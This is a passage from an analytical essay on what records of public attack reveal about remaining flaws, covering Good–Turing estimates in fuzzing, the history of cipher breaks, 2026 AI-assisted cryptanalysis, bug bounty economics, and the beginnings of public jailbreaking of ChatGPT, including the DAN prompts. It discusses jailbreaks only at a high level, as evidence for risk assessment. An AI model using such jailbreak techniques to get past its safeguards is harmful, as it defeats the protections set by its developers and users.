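A search can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, but its results can help to estimate how much the same search has left to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods for this from ecology, where researchers have long had to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. It applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of randomly generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as a caught animal and the behaviour it triggers as the animal's species.

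The chance that the next catch will be a new species can be estimated with a formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

f₁/n

where n is the number of attempts and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on a model and see 20 types of flaw exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

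This works because, if the order of the attempts makes no difference, any of the 10,000 could have come last. The last attempt would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had shown that type, which is true of exactly 20 attempts. The next attempt should therefore have about a 20 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new type. Types that testers have seen many times don't enter the formula. A search that has found 500 types, each of them repeatedly, may be nearly finished, while one that has found 25 types, 20 of them only once, probably has many more to find.

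The method also works when nobody has found a flaw, as long as the testers can record other kinds of behaviour. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted each path that an input took through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had caused no crashes and had seen 447 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. A crash would also have counted as a new species, so the chance of a new path was an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause the first crash. At AFL's speed, the 24-hour rate still meant a new path about every 15 minutes. The bound covers only the inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files, so it gives no information about the unreached share.

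Public probing rarely produces the records this method needs. People post their successes but seldom count their failures, so n is unknown. Copying also distorts f₁. If testers publish the 20 rare types from the earlier example and other people try each of them successfully 1,000 times, the record grows to 30,000 attempts and no type appears only once. The estimate falls from 0.2% to zero, even though the added attempts only repeated known ones.

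Dependence can also make the estimate too high. When testers count pieces of code as species, one unusual input may reach hundreds of new pieces. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input increases the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's.

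### When searchers learn

The Good–Turing argument requires that the order of attempts makes no difference, which is false for any search that learns from earlier attempts. The fuzzer AFL keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes variations of them, much as a person might refine a prompt that almost worked. The chance of finding a particular flaw therefore rises as the search goes on, so the earlier attempts are a poor guide to the next one. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error adaptive bias and find that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk.

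In Böhme's earlier study of libjpeg-turbo, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements ten minutes into one run. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL had reached a new part of the program.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they find a rare species and then search the surrounding area more closely. They correct for it by weighting each observation according to how likely the survey was to include it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes developing similar corrections for fuzzing, where a fuzzer can record its choices and compare its predictions with what happens. Public probing has no such record, so these corrections, like importance sampling, cannot be used there.

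### The rising cost of each discovery

Searchers find flaws more productively as they learn, but they also run out of easy ones. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the combined effect in almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They measured effort by the number of machines, since twice as many machines can try twice as many inputs per minute. They calculated the results for larger numbers of machines by rescaling the times in their data.

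Adding machines made it much faster to find the same flaws again. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could find in under a minute as many flaws as one machine had found in nearly six hours. But each additional new flaw required multiplying the number of machines, not just adding a few more. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical company that has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead.

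A simple example explains the pattern. Suppose a system has one flaw that a random attempt exposes with probability 1/10, another with probability 1/100, another with 1/1,000, and so on. A million attempts will find about six flaws, and each further flaw takes about ten times as many attempts. A second million will find only about 0.3 more on average.

For a single flaw with a known chance of discovery, doubling the attempts doubles λ, which makes a continued lack of reports much stronger evidence. But an assessor doesn't know how rare the remaining flaws are, and a doubling mostly rules out those that were only just too rare to turn up before. It therefore makes more sense to measure repeated use of one method on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is one step, than by the raw number of attempts. On that scale, going from one million attempts to two million is less than a third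 of a step.

Returns do not always diminish smoothly, even for a single method. On the program library libxml2, AFL's progress suddenly sped up late in the search, and Böhme and Falk confirmed the change by running AFL for three months. People can also switch to a new method, which may have a one in a hundred chance of finding a flaw that the old method had a one in a billion chance of finding. The old method's failures then give little indication of how long the system will hold.

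## What does cryptography's record of public attack show?

For half a century, cryptographers have published ciphers, invited strangers to attack them, and kept unusually good records of how far each attack got. Several times, new methods have broken ciphers that had long survived attack.

### How cryptographers test a cipher

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs' principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a captured key quickly, but replacing a cipher may take years. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, but modern cryptographers do so because outsiders can then look for weaknesses before anyone depends on the cipher. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards for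 civilian cryptography, has run open competitions for this purpose since 1997. Teams submit designs, anyone may attack them, and NIST narrows the field over several rounds.

Cryptographers agree on what counts as a successful attack. An attacker can always find a cipher's k-bit key by exhaustive search, which means trying all 2ᵏ possible keys. A break is any attack that takes less work than that. A similar rule applies to hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint of n bits. Their users often rely on nobody finding a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. Blind guessing finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) tries, so a break has to be faster than that.

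A break in this sense may be useless to a criminal. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that takes 2⁹⁰ operations on a scheme whose designers promised 128 bits of security. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need 39 years to complete the attack, compared with about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ operations. Cryptographers would call the scheme broken, but they keep the term "practical break" for attacks that somebody can run.

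Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of ciphers. Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, and removing rounds always weakens the cipher. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most internet traffic, has ten rounds in its 128-bit version. The best earlier attacks that Fluri and colleagues list take roughly 2¹⁶ steps against five rounds, 2⁴⁰ against six and 2¹⁰⁰ against seven. The remaining three rounds are the security margin, which allows for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

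### From DES to SIKE

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, had reviewed the design, and nobody explained publicly how the designers had chosen its substitution tables. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies the differences between the results. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use these to work out parts of the key.

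Differential cryptanalysis worked well against FEAL, the cipher whose prize nobody had won, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir's attack on all 16 rounds of DES counted as a break, but it needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages and was hardly practical. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known about the technique since 1974, had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. For about 16 years, the lack of published differential attacks on DES was no evidence that it could resist them, because if the tables had been weak, the people best placed to know would not have told the public.

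The weakness that ended DES, a key of only 56 bits, was public from the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

Hash functions have tended to fail more gradually. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner function in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in full MD5 in 2004. Finding a collision in SHA-1, which the NSA designed and NIST published in 1995, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ tries. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to do it in about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, so users had 12 years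 to move to something else. But not every advance was public. In 2012, researchers found that the spying software Flame carried a forged Microsoft signature, made with a previously unpublished kind of MD5 collision attack.

AES has held up best. NIST chose it from 15 candidates in 2000 and made it a standard in 2001. Three researchers broke the 128-bit version by the strict definition in 2011, with an attack about four times faster than exhaustive search, but it stayed in use. The stronger kinds of attack had already reached seven rounds in 2000 and have not reached an eighth since.

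NIST's later search for post-quantum algorithms, which must resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, went less smoothly. According to its reports, NIST had 69 complete submissions in 2017, 26 candidates in the second round and 15 in the third. In July 2022 it chose four for standardisation and kept another four under study. Fewer candidates were broken than eliminated, since NIST also dropped some for being slow or for resembling better ones.

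Fluri and colleagues counted candidates across four NIST competitions, leaving out most of the winners, and found practical attacks on 47 of 183, about a quarter. NIST eliminated 46 of the 47 in the first or second round, although some attacks may have come after elimination. The exception, SIKE, reached the fourth round. Rainbow, a third-round finalist, must also be missing from the count.

Researchers broke both Rainbow and SIKE in 2022. Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005, and in February Ward Beullens recovered a key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was based on an idea from 2011. NIST advanced it on 5 July, and on 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The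 attack had been possible for as long as SIKE had existed, but finding it required a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew.

### The attacks of 2026

AI models became part of this record in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's language models. The first was on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's current competition for post-quantum signatures. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

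HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice if they could find it efficiently, but hadn't established whether that was possible. The model found such a symmetry. For the small version, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in length to regain the intended security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The person guiding the model knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the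 crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The second attack, on seven-round AES-128, was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack of its kind. Such attacks look up values in an enormous table built in advance. Earlier versions had to try 256 possibilities at one stage. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The attack still assumes that someone will encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't work on the full ten-round cipher.

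This result also cost about $100,000. A researcher built the software in which Claude worked and, once it had turned to seven rounds, sent it only three substantive prompts in three days. The hard part was getting Claude to try. In early runs it reported that it had found nothing because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". After the researcher complained that models gave up because they thought the problem impossible, Claude rewrote its setup to look for new ideas. A reputation for security can thus reduce the effort put into finding attacks, and human researchers may avoid such problems for the same reason when choosing a project.

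Checking the work took longer than producing it. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a small key, but nobody can run the AES attack, so two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. The model has since found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages, compared with 2⁹⁸ pairs for the best earlier attack, and runs on a desktop computer.

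CryptanalysisBench tests whether such results are exceptional. Fluri and colleagues, who include researchers at ETH Zurich and Anthropic, assembled 191 tasks from real cryptographic designs. To pass, a model must submit a program that wins a precisely defined game, such as recovering a hidden key, and wins again with fresh random values. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Memory of published papers explains some of these successes, but the models' working shows that they often found a different attack or a variant of the known one.

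The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack, but each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently recovered the complete 128-bit key of SpoC, a design from NIST's competition for cryptography on small devices, through a flaw that nobody seems to have reported before. Some of the 142 had left their competitions early and few people had studied them since, which is mostly why no attacks on them had been published.

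In November, Anthropic turned to the mathematics behind NIST's new post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient to use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG, a review group of outside cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's advantage appears only as one dimension of the lattice grows very large. The two main standards fix that dimension at 256, and the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the group, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, that the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe". Cryptographers took the result seriously because it contained algorithmic ideas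 that were new to them.

### The December disclosure

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the systems have.

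The companies say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice results. NIST (2026) also said it remains confident in those standards, although its assessment concerned the research Anthropic had reported. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

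Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, said how much the attacks reduce their security or published the methods. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, makes an informed guess from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA tells operators to remove several algorithms but doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

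The public also does not know who found the weaknesses first. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about them. The history of DES makes the question reasonable, but it is not evidence that the NSA knew.

### Survival depends on the methods of the day

The joint statement defends the companies' research by saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Its findings show that the value of this test depends heavily on who makes the attempts and what tools they use. Some systems that had earned trust this way turned out to contain old weaknesses once a new kind of searcher arrived. SIKE withstood attack until someone thought to use Kani's theorem, and reviewers studied HAWK for two years without finding its symmetry.

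In the probability model, these flaws belonged to the unreached share, u, until somebody had the right idea, so u depends on the date. In the earlier example, which started at 50% with u = 0.3, silence could not bring the probability of a flaw below 23%. If a new method makes two-thirds of the unreached flaws findable, u falls to 0.1. If a thorough search with that method also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. New methods are therefore the main threat to a record of survival, but testing with them is also the best way to improve it.

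CIRG applies this reasoning to lattices. Anthropic had also looked for better attacks on unstructured lattices and better attacks using ordinary computers, and found none against the mainstream systems. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the post-quantum security of systems based on unstructured lattices. It also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. An assessor needs these details to estimate λ, and companies that announce only their successes leave them out.

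The value of a record of public attack may therefore depend little on its age. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the government's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. By the standard he set out in 1998, older algorithms usually deserve more trust because more people have analysed them. Quantum computers are one reason to switch. The advice also makes sense if the latest methods have exposed weaknesses in some of the older algorithms but not in the newer ones, though the public has to take this largely on the word of the government and the companies.

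### How far ciphers resemble AI models

People who trust an AI model because it has survived public attack are using an argument that cryptographers developed for a very different kind of system.

AES has not changed since 2001, so an attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use today, and each new attempt adds to that evidence. Commercial AI models change so often that a jailbreak that failed last spring may have been tested on a system that no longer exists. A model with publicly released weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is more like a cipher in this respect because anyone can keep testing the same copy. Even in cryptography, only the algorithm stays fixed, while the software that implements it can change and contain errors. Anthropic's model had already found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before its work on algorithms.

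Cryptographers can also read the whole design of AES and calculate how a change in the input spreads from round to round. Most people who probe a commercial AI model see only its answers, not its training data, weights or filters, so they cannot look for flaws by studying the design. Secrecy may slow attackers, but it slows honest researchers too, and the safeguards may fail if the details leak. Publishing the weights would only partly solve this, because researchers can explain only fragments of what a model's billions of weights do. Nobody chose those weights one by one, whereas the designers of AES could give a reason for each part of the cipher.

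There is little to argue about when a cipher fails, because anyone can check whether a program recovers the key. Whether a model has given dangerous help is often a matter of degree. The strict definition of failure also lets cryptographers measure partial progress. SHA-1's users learned of the danger 12 years before the first collision because researchers could say exactly how much work an attack would save. The closest equivalent for AI models is probably the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues measure, which can show a refusal weakening before it fails. But AI researchers have no counterpart to testing a cipher with some of its rounds removed. A smaller model, or one without its filters, may fail in different ways from the full system, so nobody can measure a model's safety margin the way cryptographers count the rounds an attack has not broken.

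Breaking a famous cipher can make a cryptographer's career, so anyone who does it has a strong reason to publish. This incentive is strongest for prominent targets, as SpoC's undiscovered flaw suggests, and it does not apply to people whose employers want the result kept secret. Finding a new jailbreak brings less prestige because people find so many. Showing that a model would work against its operators in some rare situation might bring much more, but it could take months, and experts might still disagree about what the result meant. The public also usually cannot attack an AI model until it is in use. NIST's candidates, by contrast, face years of attack before anyone relies on them, which is why HAWK's failure harmed no users.

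The largest difference between a cipher and a language model may be size. The specification of AES fits in a short booklet, and the cipher does one job on blocks of 128 bits. A language model accepts text on any subject, may carry out long tasks with other software, and can fail in far more ways. Cryptanalysts who study AES all examine the same few operations, but a thousand people who probe a chatbot may each examine a different part of its behaviour, leaving few people on any one part. Even concentrated attention can miss a flaw for a long time. Specialists took 17 years to find the attack that broke Rainbow, a scheme that fits in a few pages of algebra.

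## How much do crowds and bounties find in ordinary software?

Ordinary software resembles an AI model more closely than a cipher does. A browser or an operating system contains millions of lines of code, changes several times a year and has parts that few people look at. For decades, outsiders have searched such programs for flaws, first as volunteers and later for money, and researchers have measured some of the results.

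### Many eyes

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He meant it for open-source software, whose code anyone may read. His longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. This is plausible for problems that users run into. In Google's most popular open-source projects, for instance, the share of code changes that fix bugs is 27% higher than in its less popular ones, probably because more people notice the bugs. But ordinary use may never trigger a security flaw.

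Two flaws that became public in 2014 are the standard counterexamples. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted a large part of the web's traffic. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and two years passed before Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon separately found the flaw. Shellshock was in Bash, a program that runs commands on most Unix-like systems, and it let outsiders run commands of their own. Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist, found it in September 2014, but it had been there since 1989.

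Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". OpenSSL had only one full-time developer before Heartbleed. It then received money and attention, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in it. Within days of the Shellshock announcement, others found several more flaws in the same part of Bash, two of them with the fuzzer AFL. Millions of people had used both programs, but the expected number of finds, λ, had been small because so few people were searching for flaws.

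### What a bounty buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties paid for vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of about $1,200. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, an average of about $3,000. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

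The bounty programmes cost little to run. According to the trade publication Network Computing, the researchers put the average cost at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for a single developer on a browser security team. One reason is that hunters are not paid for searches that find nothing. The typical recipient in either programme had earned only one reward.

Even the most productive bug hunters often earned little. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the American security company Trail of Bits, examines the top participants in two datasets. Facebook's top seven found an average of 0.87 bugs a month and earned $34,255 a year. The top six on HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, found 1.17 a month and earned $16,544 a year. Some earned far more, including a Facebook participant who made $183,000 in 21 months, but few specialists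 would give up a salary for typical bounty earnings. Flaws that take months of full-time work to find are therefore likely to get less attention than the number of registered hunters suggests. In browsers, outside hunters tend to find different types of vulnerability from those that criminals exploit, so even a busy programme may cover the most dangerous types poorly.

### Why hunters move on

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, studied public data from HackerOne and Wooyun, which was then the main Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites. Organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports, but the number of reports was declining at a considerable number of organisations. A decline could mean that few flaws remained or that the people looking for them had left.

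Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that bug hunters have strong reasons to leave a programme. They studied the date and size of each reward in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most programmes had a burst of finds in their first weeks. After that, the number of finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme ten times as old receives about 40% as many. There were exceptions, such as Twitter's programme, where finds stayed almost constant.

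For a single hunter in a single programme, the chance of reaching a kth find fell as k^(−1.85), while the total reward for k finds grew as k^1.40. Their product, a rough measure of the expected payoff, fell as k^(−0.45). For hunters who spread their work over all the programmes, the exponents were −1.05 and 1.24, so the payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. These figures leave out the hunters' time, which nobody had recorded. Hunters therefore do better by moving to a new programme, where the easy flaws are still available. In the simplest regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme.

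The number of finds in a bounty programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds. This looks much better than Böhme and Falk's result for fuzzers, where each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. Maillart and colleagues attribute it to hunters' different skills and ways of thinking, whereas identical fuzzers all search in the same way. But software with many easy flaws probably also attracts more hunters, so the comparison does not show that doubling the crowd for a particular piece of software would double the finds.

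Other work on the same platform makes it less clear why reports decline. An early version of Sridhar's *Hacking for Good*, written at Stanford University, also found that new programmes draw reports away from existing ones, but did not confirm that reports fall as a programme ages. The published version (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion on both points. Because the results depend so much on the analysis, it would be risky to treat a lack of reports as evidence that there are no flaws left to find.

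### What higher pay changes

Sridhar and Ng also estimated the price elasticity of hunters' work, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in pay. At the median it was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the pay would bring only about 10% to 20% more valid reports.

A change at Google in July 2024 allowed a more direct test. The company raised the maximum reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using data on 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. The programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the change, an increase of roughly a third. The overall elasticity with respect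 to rewards was 0.206, close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate.

The response for Tier 0 was far larger. Hunters had found six Tier 0 flaws in the previous 18 months, and they found 20 in the next six months. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.2 to 32 because there were so few flaws. Two smaller Google programmes that had not raised their rewards showed no significant change. However, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud services in October 2024, which may have drawn some extra attention.

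Wang and colleagues also found that Google's higher rewards hardly increased the number of newcomers, though a few newcomers were unusually productive. The rewards had more effect on where experienced hunters searched, shifting their attention to the most valuable flaws.

Some of the 20 flaws may have been new, but Google's most sensitive systems probably did not become ten times as faulty in July 2024. The earlier rate of one find every three months mostly reflected how little skilled effort had gone into searching them. Treating that rate as a measure of their security would have been too optimistic, even though the programme was one of the largest in the world and had been running for more than a decade.

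### Do the flaws run out?

If people find and fix flaws faster than developers add new ones, a program should become safer with age, and finds should become rarer even if the search continues at the same pace. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this with a US government database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. If a program starts with N flaws and each has the same constant chance b per unit of time of being the next find, then the expected rate of discovery after time t is

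N b e^(−bt)

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which together had about 300 recorded vulnerabilities. He fitted each system's data with a straight line and with an exponential curve, in which the rate halves at regular intervals, and neither showed a statistically significant decline for any of the four. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

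Pooling all the data did produce a decline, with a half-life of about two and a half years. But that method exaggerates how quickly flaws run out, because programs released near the end of the study could not yet contain any old flaws. Rescorla concluded that finding and publishing flaws might not be worth the effort, since publishing a flaw reveals it to criminals who might never have found it themselves.

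Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied in *Milk or Wine* with a more careful study of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security their priority. They used the complete history of its code to establish when each flaw first appeared. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 had been present from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

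Ozment and Schechter then tried seven statistical models of how software improves as people remove its faults. Only one fitted the data and predicted the next find acceptably well. According to that model, the discovery rate for original flaws had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and people had found 67.6% of them, which would leave about 42 flaws undiscovered. The decline was slow, as half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years.

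Both studies may be right about the systems they examined, but neither could measure search effort. Fewer reports about OpenBSD might mean that fewer people were looking, and reports about Windows might have stayed steady because people were searching harder for a shrinking number of flaws. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people making security fixes in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

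Shi, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, collecting 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this fall occurs because people have had the least time to find flaws in the newest releases. Half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before a fix, and a tenth lasted more than seven years.

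Newly written code showed no steady improvement in either system. Depletion therefore supports confidence mainly in code that stays the same. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter examined had not changed in seven and a half years.

### Old flaws and new searchers

HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for secret flaws, which the company built with researchers from MIT and Harvard. In the model, bounties help most with less mature software, and defenders deplete attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently by encouraging better search tools. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so the second conclusion does not obviously serve its interests.

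Much better tools for finding flaws arrived in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let outsiders crash a machine over the network. The flaw had been in the code for nearly all of the period that the two OpenBSD studies cover, but neither could count it because nobody had found it. The search took about a thousand runs of the model and cost less than $20,000. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without trying the input that made it fail.

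Anthropic said at the time that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, more than 99% of which still had no fix. Other people had confirmed far fewer. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports by hand agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Later in April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. At the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data, people would have needed about 18 months to report that many. The comparison is rough, because the flaws varied in severity and Firefox had changed since 2020.

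### When reports become cheap

AI models have also made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had offered bounties since 2019 and had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports they received described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty in January 2026, hoping that people would stop sending worthless reports without a reward.

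If 15% of reports are valid, a developer reads about seven for each real vulnerability. At 5%, the developer reads 20, and a small team of volunteers may reject a true report by mistake or take months to reach it. Such a delay has the same effect on the public record as a lower reporting share, s, even though the finder reported the flaw. Ending the bounty may also reduce λ by removing the incentive for careful hunters. For both reasons, a lack of confirmed flaws in an overloaded programme is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years earlier.

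Despite the poor reports, AI tools could help find real flaws. In autumn 2025, curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs from lists that a researcher, Joshua Rogers, had compiled with AI tools and checked. By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that good reports had largely replaced the worthless ones, and that there were so many they took up hours of each day. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, had stopped accepting submissions in March because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. A programme in that position may have a long list of known flaws and no time to look into new ones.

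### Earlier confidence in hindsight

A single old flaw does not show that people were wrong to trust the program that contained it. Suppose an assessor gave each of 100 well-reviewed programs a 1% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw. Finding one such flaw among them would be no surprise. But if a new method found serious flaws in ten of the programs, the 1% estimate would almost certainly be too low. If that estimate were correct and the programs' chances were independent, the probability of ten or more having such flaws would be less than one in ten million.

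Nobody can do this calculation properly for the 2026 finds, because AI companies have not published a full list of their unsuccessful searches, for software or for ciphers. The chances are also not independent, because well-reviewed programs have mostly been through the same kinds of review, and a new method can expose old flaws in many of them at once. The OpenBSD find is therefore a reason to be less confident in other programs with a similar history, including those where nobody has found a flaw yet.

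As with ciphers, a program's record can also improve when a new search method finds little. In May 2026, Stenberg reported on a search of curl's code with Mythos Preview. The model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, of low severity. This result is much stronger evidence of curl's security than another year of ordinary use would have been.

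## What has public probing of AI models found so far?

The public has been probing language models for much less time than browsers or ciphers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were sharing prompts that got around its rules. Users wrote many versions of DAN, the best-known jailbreak, as OpenAI blocked earlier ones. Nobody recorded how many people took part or how often they failed, but many had no special training and did it for fun.

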